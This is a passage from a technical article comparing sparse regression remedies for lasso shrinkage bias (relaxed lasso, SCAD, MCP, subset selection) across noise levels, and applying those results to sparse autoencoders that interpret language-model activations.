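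## How the remedies compare at different noise levels

With λ = 1, the methods from the earlier sections turn the least-squares values 5, 3, 2 and 0.8 into the codes below. The last column gives each method's degrees of freedom on an orthonormal atom whose true coefficient is zero, for noise with variance 1. A higher value means the method follows noise more closely.

| Method | Code | Degrees of freedom on an irrelevant atom |
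|---|---|---|
| Least squares, or debiased lasso | 5, 3, 2, 0.8 | 1 |
| Refitted lasso, or hard thresholding at 1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.80 |
| Relaxed lasso, half the shrinkage | 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive lasso, γ = 1 | 4.80, 2.67, 1.50, 0 | 0.48 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.47 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 5, 2.59, 1, 0 | 0.34 |
| Lasso | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.32 |

Best subset selection with three atoms also gives 5, 3, 2 and 0.

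### Why removing bias can increase the error

All these methods except the two in the first row select an irrelevant atom in 32% of samples, but they keep different amounts of noise when they do. For a single orthonormal atom, the degrees of freedom equal the covariance between the least-squares value z and the estimate θ̂, divided by the noise variance σ². The lasso has 0.32 degrees of freedom, which is its probability of selecting the atom, while hard thresholding has 0.80 because it does not shrink the noise it selects.

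If µ is the true coefficient and df stands for the degrees of freedom, the mean squared error is

E(θ̂ − µ)² = E(θ̂ − z)² + 2σ²·df − σ²

The first term on the right is the average squared distance between the estimate and the least-squares value. Removing shrinkage lowers this term but can raise df. For a true coefficient of 5, the lasso and hard thresholding both have a df of almost exactly 1, so switching to hard thresholding lowers the first term with almost no change in df, and the error falls from 2 to 1. For a true coefficient of zero, the switch lowers the first term by 0.32 but raises the second by 0.97, so the error rises from 0.15 to 0.80.

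Searching through many candidates makes this worse. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) considers the extreme case in which every true coefficient is zero. Best subset selection then returns the worst of all the least-squares fits with k predictors, because it picks the one that fits the noise most closely.

Suppose there are 100 orthonormal atoms whose true coefficients are all zero, and the noise has variance 1. Least squares on ten atoms chosen in advance has an average total squared error of 10. Picking the ten atoms with the largest least-squares coefficients instead raises both the error and the degrees of freedom to about 43. A lasso that selects ten atoms on average has 10 degrees of freedom and an error of about 3.

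### The 2017 comparison

Hastie and colleagues compared the prediction accuracy of the lasso, the relaxed lasso, best subset selection and forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time. They tested each method at ten signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0.05 to 6. The SNR is the variance of the predictable part of the response divided by the variance of the noise. Even a perfect model can explain only SNR/(1 + SNR) of the response's variance, which is 5% at an SNR of 0.05, 50% at 1 and 86% at 6.

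In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder found that best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso, but they used SNRs of about 2 to 10. Hastie and colleagues consider that range unrealistic for many applications. In their experience, models of noisy observational data rarely explain 50% of the variance, and 20% may be more typical.

Their simulations covered four problem sizes, three levels of correlation between predictors and four patterns of coefficients, and they ran each combination ten times. For every method, they chose the tuning parameters that predicted best on a separate validation set. The table shows results for the case they present in detail, in which neighboring predictors have a correlation of 0.35 and all the nonzero coefficients equal 1.

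| Observations, predictors, relevant predictors | SNR at which best subset overtakes the lasso | Coefficient in standard errors | √(2 log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 5 | about 1.22 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 500, 100, 5 | about 0.42 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 50, 1,000, 5 | no clear advantage up to 6 | 5.2 at SNR 6 | 3.7 |
| 100, 1,000, 10 | no clear advantage up to 6 | 5.0 at SNR 6 | 3.7 |

The last two columns, calculated from the design, help explain why the crossing point varies so much. The third column is a typical relevant coefficient divided by the standard error it would have if the analyst knew which predictors were relevant. The fourth is roughly the largest value, in standard errors, that noise alone produces among p predictors. In the first two settings, best subset selection overtakes the lasso when the coefficients are about one and a half times that value. With 1,000 predictors, the coefficients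 are still slightly below that point even at an SNR of 6. Which method predicts better therefore depends on the number of observations and candidate predictors as well as the SNR.

Theory points the same way. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, studied the largest error a method can have when k of p coefficients are nonzero and their typical size is τ standard errors. They let p grow and the share k/p shrink, and found that the best method depends on how τ compares with √log(p/k):

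- If τ approaches zero, ridge regression is optimal, and its advantage over setting every coefficient to zero is tiny.
- If τ grows more slowly than √log(p/k), an estimator with both an L1 and a squared L2 penalty is nearly optimal.

In both cases, the worst-case error of best subset selection grows without bound relative to the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve. Older theory did not show this because it allowed coefficients of any size. The hardest problems then have strong signals, and both the lasso and best subset selection achieve the best possible rate on those problems.

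Hastie and colleagues found that the relaxed lasso performed best overall. It matched the lasso at low SNRs and best subset selection at high ones, and with 1,000 predictors it was noticeably better than both at high SNRs. Its second tuning parameter, set using validation data, controlled how much shrinkage to keep. The ordinary lasso, tuned for prediction, again selected many more predictors.

The comparison may understate how well best subset selection can perform, because the solver had only three minutes for each subset size. With 1,000 predictors, it proved its solution optimal for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average. Forward stepwise selection took less than a second and performed about as well. All four methods also explained similar shares of the variance.

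### Adding shrinkage to subset selection

Mazumder and colleagues keep the limit on the number of predictors but shrink the coefficients. In the notation used here, one version of their method minimizes

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, with at most k nonzero coefficients

For orthonormal atoms, the L1 version keeps the k largest values and reduces each by λ. With k = 3 and λ = ½, the running example becomes 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0, the same as under the half-relaxed lasso. A second version penalizes the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm.

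They tested both versions with up to 1,000 predictors, of which seven were relevant. At an SNR of 1, best subset selection predicted poorly, even though validation led it to select fewer than seven predictors. The versions with shrinkage predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge regression, with far fewer predictors than the lasso. At higher SNRs, they behaved much like best subset selection.

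In another test, Mazumder and colleagues used real gene-expression data from 72 leukemia patients to simulate a response that depended on ten genes, with an SNR of 2. Best subset selection with an added L1 penalty predicted best, with eight genes. The lasso needed about 30, and best subset selection without the penalty started to overfit at four.

They object that the relaxed lasso inherits the lasso's selection errors, because it takes its support from the lasso. In the earlier example where a false fifth atom overlaps with all four true ones, the false atom enters the lasso solution at λ = 3.87 and stays there for every smaller λ. The relaxed lasso therefore cannot return the first three atoms alone, however it is tuned. Subset selection with k = 3 and an L1 penalty of ½ returns exactly those three, with coefficients 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

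Mazumder and colleagues did not test the relaxed lasso, because the 2017 comparison appeared as they were finishing their paper. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (Sarwar, Sauk and Sahinidis, 2020) provides part of the missing test, using 10,000 strongly correlated predictors, 50 of them relevant, and an SNR of 1. The relaxed lasso found more of the relevant predictors than two subset selection methods with shrinkage, but a larger share of its selections was false. This supports the objection when avoiding false selections is important, but does not show that the relaxed lasso is worse in general.

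Sarwar and colleagues also compared fast approximations to subset selection with and without shrinkage. Given enough data, both kinds selected variables about equally well, but those without shrinkage still predicted worse. Shrinkage can therefore improve prediction even when the selection is good.

### Comparisons that include SCAD and MCP

The 2017 comparison left out SCAD and MCP, which Hastie and colleagues expected to fall between the lasso and best subset selection. The relaxed lasso did better than MCP in the test by Sarwar and colleagues, but that test covered only one noise level. In Zhang's simulations, which had many more observations per relevant predictor, MCP selected the right variables far more often than the lasso.

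Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, included both penalties in a benchmark on two real gene-expression data sets. The first covers 7,129 genes in 72 leukemia patients, and the task is to distinguish two types of leukemia. The second covers 22,283 genes in 85 brain tumors of two grades. Chang and Chen split each data set at random 100 times into training, validation and test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

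| Method | Leukemia: balanced accuracy | Leukemia: genes selected | Brain tumors: balanced accuracy | Brain tumors: genes selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.92 | 33 | 0.79 | 36 |
| Relaxed lasso | 0.93 | 25 | 0.78 | 22 |
| SCAD | 0.91 | 25 | 0.79 | 30 |
| MCP | 0.91 | 19 | 0.76 | 19 |
| Forward stepwise | 0.84 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |

The first three methods are hard to separate by accuracy because the standard errors are about 0.01. They differ mainly in how many genes they select. MCP selected about half as many as the lasso, with little loss of accuracy on leukemia and a somewhat larger loss on brain tumors. Nobody knows which genes matter in these data, so the benchmark cannot show which method selected the right ones.

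Chang and Chen measured selection directly, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true variables found with the share of selected variables that are true. Their simulations were based on the 2017 design but did not include SCAD and MCP. At high SNRs, subset methods selected well if the relevant predictors were spread out, but not if they were next to each other and strongly correlated. With ten predictors and an SNR of 1.22, raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.7 lowered the F1 score of best subset selection from about 0.9 to 0.75. Removing shrinkage does not guarantee better selection when predictors are strongly correlated.

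### The criticism of the oracle property

With suitable tuning, the adaptive lasso, SCAD and MCP have the oracle property. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, argue that this property is a misleading guide to an estimator's accuracy in a real sample. They start from Hodges' estimator, the hard-thresholded average from the previous section.

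The table shows the estimator's mean squared error multiplied by n, for observations with variance 1. The plain average has a scaled error of 1 whatever the true mean.

| Observations | True mean 0 | True mean 0.5 | Worst true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 5.6 (at 0.30) |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 69 (at 0.09) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 858 (at 0.03) |

At the two fixed means, the error behaves as the oracle property implies, but the worst-case error keeps growing as n increases. The mean at which the worst case occurs moves toward zero and eventually falls below any fixed nonzero mean, so the oracle property, which describes the error at fixed means, does not cover it.

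Leeb and Pötscher prove that the worst-case scaled squared error also grows without limit for every estimator that sets zero coefficients to zero with probability approaching one. Suppose the true coefficient is s/√n, for a fixed s. The data then look too much like data from a zero coefficient for any test to separate the two with certainty, however large n is. An estimator that returns zero with probability approaching one when the coefficient is zero must therefore also do so when it is s/√n. Its squared error, multiplied by n, is then s², which has no upper limit because s can be any number. The scaled error of least squares stays bounded.

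They also repeated an eight-predictor simulation that Fan and Li had used to support SCAD, but varied the true coefficients. SCAD did better than least squares at the original values, where five coefficients were exactly zero. When those five were small but not zero, SCAD's worst-case error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and about three times with 960. With the original, weaker tuning, the worst-case error was still about twice that of least squares, but this ratio no longer grew with the sample size.

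Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, add that the oracle property is easy to obtain. They take an ordinary estimator such as least squares, set its small coefficients to zero and adjust the others. The result has the oracle property but can still estimate some coefficients badly, so the property alone is a weak reason to choose a method.

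One defense of the oracle property is that it concerns coefficients well above the noise. Zhang's theorem for MCP, for example, covers only such coefficients. In Leeb and Pötscher's simulations, SCAD also performs well if every coefficient is either very close to zero or quite large. The worst-case error is also less alarming when it is not multiplied by the number of observations, n. For Hodges' estimator, the unmultiplied error falls from 0.056 with 100 observations to 0.0009 with a million, though more slowly than the error of the plain average.

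This defense is convincing when theory or earlier data suggest a clear gap between the relevant coefficients and zero. It is weaker when many effects are small, because an analyst cannot tell from the same noisy data whether such a gap exists.

### Which method suits which conditions

If most relevant coefficients are no larger than the noise, shrinkage is worth keeping. Ridge regression is a good choice when only prediction matters, and the lasso is a good choice when the analyst also wants fewer predictors. Refitting, hard thresholding and unshrunk subset selection are risky here because they keep the noise in the selected coefficients at full size.

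When coefficients are well above the noise, the lasso's bias becomes the larger problem. MCP and SCAD can then remove most of it, as can the adaptive lasso if it has a good initial estimate. If the predictors are also strongly correlated and it matters exactly which ones are selected, MCP or subset selection with some shrinkage is a better choice than the relaxed lasso, which can't select a better set of predictors than the lasso does. MCP and subset selection can still confuse predictors that are nearly interchangeable.

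An analyst who does not know the noise level and mainly wants good predictions should start with the relaxed lasso. It takes only slightly more computation than the lasso, and the analyst can use validation data to choose the amount of shrinkage. If there is too little data to choose that amount reliably, the ordinary lasso is safer than a full refit.

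## Where regression results stop applying to learned dictionaries

SAEs differ from regression in three ways, each of which changes what the remedies can do. In a regression, the predictors are part of the data, a solver finds the exact minimum, and the theory assumes a true set of relevant predictors plus independent noise. An SAE learns its predictors and replaces the solver with a single encoder pass. Nobody knows the true features behind a language model's activations, or how much of an activation is noise.

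### The penalty also changes the atoms

Unless atoms have a fixed length, an SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by making them longer and their activations smaller. In the running example with λ = 1, atoms of length 10 would contribute 4.9, 2.9, 1.9 and 0.7 to the reconstruction, instead of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The shrinkage nearly disappears, but so does the sparsity, since the fourth latent is now active. Even longer atoms would bring the result closer to plain least squares.

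*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) prevents this rescaling by fixing every atom's length at one, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do. Multiplying each activation in the penalty by its atom's length, which gives λ Σ hᵢ‖dᵢ‖, also works because rescaling then leaves the penalty unchanged. Concave penalties need one of these safeguards too, but a penalty on the L0 count does not, because rescaling never changes the count.

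Even with unit-length atoms, the penalty affects which atoms the SAE learns. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and occur together, each with strength 3. Two separate atoms need activations totaling 6, while a single atom halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 4.24. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its penalty by adding an atom for the combination, even if both concepts also occur alone.

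With λ = 1, the lasso gives the combined atom an activation of 3.24 and leaves the two separate latents at zero. Refitting raises the activation to 4.24 but still leaves the separate latents at zero. Concave and L0 penalties don't prevent this either, because the combined atom also reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

Conmy, Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured how the L1 penalty affects the dictionaries that SAEs learn. They trained SAEs with different penalties on a one-layer language model, discarded the encoders, and used the same solver to compute new codes for each decoder. The best dictionary came from an SAE with 99 active latents per input. Even when the solver could use only about 20 latents, this dictionary preserved more of the language model's performance than an SAE trained to use that many. Larger models gave similar results. A strong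 penalty during training therefore makes the dictionary worse in a way that better activations cannot correct, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a weak penalty followed by thresholding is sometimes better.

Results from Bal's toy model suggest the opposite. When the number of active latents per input rose from about four to between 13 and 15, the share of well-represented features recovered fell from 77% to 15% for L1 SAEs and from 100% to 11% for TopK SAEs, even though the reconstructions became much more accurate. The two studies measured different things. A dictionary can reconstruct inputs better while its atoms move away from the true features, and only a synthetic test can detect that movement.

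### What a single encoder pass cannot compute

The encoder's code usually differs from the best sparse code for the same dictionary. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

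A standard encoder can fail to recover coefficients that a solver can find. Take three atoms of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, with one or two active on each input and only positive coefficients. Every input has exactly one such code, and a solver can find it. For the first latent to equal the first atom's coefficient whatever the second atom's coefficient is, its encoder weights must have an inner product of 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second. For the same reason, their inner product with the third atom must be 0. But the three atoms sum to zero, so their inner products with any encoder weights must also sum to zero, while the required values sum to 1.

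O'Neill and colleagues proved that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, no encoder with one linear step and a ReLU recovers every code, even when compressed sensing theory guarantees that a solver can. The theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case, so an encoder may still be nearly right on most inputs. How far it falls short of a solver has to be measured experimentally.

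In their main synthetic tests, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features that shared 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated activations. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and a solver that started from the SAE's code scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with a solver beat all the others by more than 10%.

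Google DeepMind's inference-time optimization applies a solver called gradient pursuit to a trained SAE's dictionary. The solver repeatedly adds the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, moves all active coefficients along the gradient, and sets negative ones to zero. It has no L1 penalty, so it has no shrinkage bias. With the same number of active latents, it preserved considerably more of the language model's performance than the original encoder. It also consistently beat refitting the encoder's strongest latents, so part of the gain came from choosing different latents. For one latent that Conmy and Nanda's team examined, the encoder and the solver agreed closely on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones.

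More accurate codes are not necessarily more useful for interpretability. Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a powerful solver might find features that the language model could not read out and does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation. They trained three methods on GPT-2 small and measured how well a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted when the latents fired. The median score was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and a solver-based method, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. This favors better encoders but not solvers, although O'Neill and colleagues think their solver was poorly tuned.

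The other obstacle is compute. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse coding algorithms can handle tens of millions of latents. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* partially answers this with a method that builds a dictionary from sampled activations, adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs badly. The method takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it fast enough to use on Llama 3.1 405B.

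*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tests a compromise, an encoder that runs five steps of iterative hard thresholding with learned matrices. On noiseless synthetic data with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this encoder lowered the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On activations from Pythia-160M, it lowered the error only from 0.179 to 0.148.

### Whether the lasso solution is too unstable to learn

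Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a shallow encoder cannot learn the lasso solution when atoms overlap strongly, because small changes in the input then cause large changes in the code. With two active atoms whose inner product is ρ, the change in the code can be up to 1/√(1 − ρ) times as large as the change in the input. This factor is 1 for perpendicular atoms, 3.2 for ρ = 0.9 and 10 for ρ = 0.99. An encoder needs large weights to follow such changes, but they expect gradient descent to keep the weights moderate. Training would then push the unstable latents below the ReLU threshold, where they get no gradient and stay dead.

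For atoms in general position, the lasso's codes change continuously with the input, but they can change steeply. The adaptive elastic net SAE paper therefore goes too far in calling the map from inputs to codes discontinuous. The squared penalty in its SAE limits the steepness to 1/(2√(2λ₂)), which is about 35 at the paper's λ₂ of 0.0001. Without the penalty, two atoms reach that steepness only if their correlation ρ exceeds 0.999, so the guarantee helps only with near-duplicates.

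Chaudhry and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 active atoms per input and no noise, using a coherence parameter ρ to set the expected inner product between atoms. At ρ = 0.9, standard L1 SAEs produced either dense, heavily shrunken codes or nearly empty ones, depending on the settings. They describe this result only in words, and their table for this test leaves out standard L1 SAEs.

The test shows that strong overlap disrupts training, but it is weak evidence that the lasso's instability is the cause. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, yet more than 95% of their latents died. A rough calculation for the 16 true atoms also gives a steepness of only about 4, which does not require extreme encoder weights.

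Dictionaries learned from language models also seem to overlap much less. Nelson and colleagues measured how far sets of 80 atoms competing on the same input are from orthonormal. Their figure for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M implies a typical inner product of about 0.05, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Some pairs overlap far more, with inner products as high as about 0.99 in Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M. Instability is therefore more likely to affect particular groups of latents than the whole code.

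### No true support to check against

Selection consistency and the oracle property describe what happens as the number of observations grows. For an SAE that number is fixed, because the observations are the dimensions of one activation vector. More text can improve the dictionary, but it doesn't add observations for estimating any single code.

Researchers also choose the number of active latents to balance readability against reconstruction, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out, whereas compressed sensing treats that number as an unknown property of the data. Outside synthetic data, nobody can tell whether 32 active latents is closer to the true number than 128.

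Recent theoretical work studies instead when training recovers the true features, assuming that they exist and combine linearly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data can determine a minimal set of features, even if their number is unknown. The conditions include a limit on how many features each input contains and at least as many inputs as features. The data then contain enough information to identify the features, but this does not imply that SAE training finds them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that training without a penalty can recover the features if they are so sparse that two almost never occur together, and if no two have a positive inner product. In general, recovery fails. This result is consistent with the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, which applies only when at least two features can be active.

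Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. For example, if two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur one at a time, an SAE with four latents whose atoms point diagonally between the feature axes can reconstruct both perfectly. Each feature activates two latents, and no atom matches a feature.

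A TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss with this dictionary as with the correct one, but with k = 1 only the correct one gives zero error. An L1 penalty also favors the correct dictionary, because the diagonal activations add up to 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty that causes shrinkage can therefore help identify the atoms, and a method without it depends more on k being small enough. This may be why Bal's TopK SAEs recovered so few features at k = 13.

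Training can also stop at a poor solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent fires for both of two perpendicular features while a second latent is dead. Every gradient is zero, although a better solution exists. Removing shrinkage does not revive the second latent.

Nobody can check recovery on real activations, so Nelson and colleagues measure how consistent the codes are between two training runs. They match the atoms of the two SAEs and compare which latents are active on each input. For TopK SAEs with k = 40 on Pythia-160M, the overlap was 0.398, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 latents. Allowing negative activations raised the number of shared latents to about 31. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its two runs shared only about 22 latents, so optimizing each code better did not make the codes more reproducible.

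Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct almost perfectly, the atoms active on any pair of inputs are close to orthonormal, and features occur in varied enough combinations. Errors of 0.15 to 0.18 are too large to meet the first condition. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, because two runs can make the same mistake.

### What counts as noise

Chaudhry and colleagues report explained variances of 0.76 and 0.90 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. The regression comparisons calculate explained variance as SNR/(1 + SNR), so these values would correspond to SNRs of about 3 and 9. In regression studies, little shrinkage generally works better in that range, though the advantage is less clear when predictors far outnumber observations. Comparing SAEs with regression in this way is an inference with a serious weakness.

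The two figures come from the same language model, and only the number of active latents changes, from 32 to 128. With 16 latents, the explained variance is 0.68 and the apparent SNR is about 2. The noise in the activations cannot have changed, so the calculation mostly reflects the chosen sparsity. It also fails on Nelson and colleagues' noiseless synthetic data, where the one-step encoder's error of 0.318 would again give an SNR of about 2, although the true SNR was infinite.

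Apart from rounding, a language model's activations are a fixed function of the text. An SAE's residual is therefore largely structure that the SAE missed, such as absent atoms, inaccurate codes and features that do not combine linearly. The five-step encoder's lower error on Pythia-160M supports this, because a better SAE could explain at least part of the earlier residual.

Structure missing from the dictionary affects the remedies differently from independent noise, because the errors it causes need not average out. Suppose an input contains 5 units of a known atom and 2 units of a missing atom, and the inner product between the two atoms is 0.4. Least squares on the known atom gives 5.8, and the lasso with λ = 1 gives 4.8. Refitting removes the shrinkage but overstates the known atom's activation whenever the two features occur together. The lasso is closer here only because its shrinkage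 happens to nearly cancel the error from the missing atom.

Interference inside the encoder is a better counterpart of regression noise. Suppose 40 atoms of strength 1 are active, pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions, and the encoder computes the inner product of each atom with the input. The values for inactive latents then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the largest of some 4,000 is typically about 0.8. An active latent has a value of about 1, or 4.4 standard deviations. Under the formulas for the two rules, hard thresholding has a squared error about 30% lower than soft thresholding when each uses its best threshold. This rough calculation supports removing the shrinkage from clearly active latents, but the threshold has to be so high that most activations of strength 0.5 would be lost.
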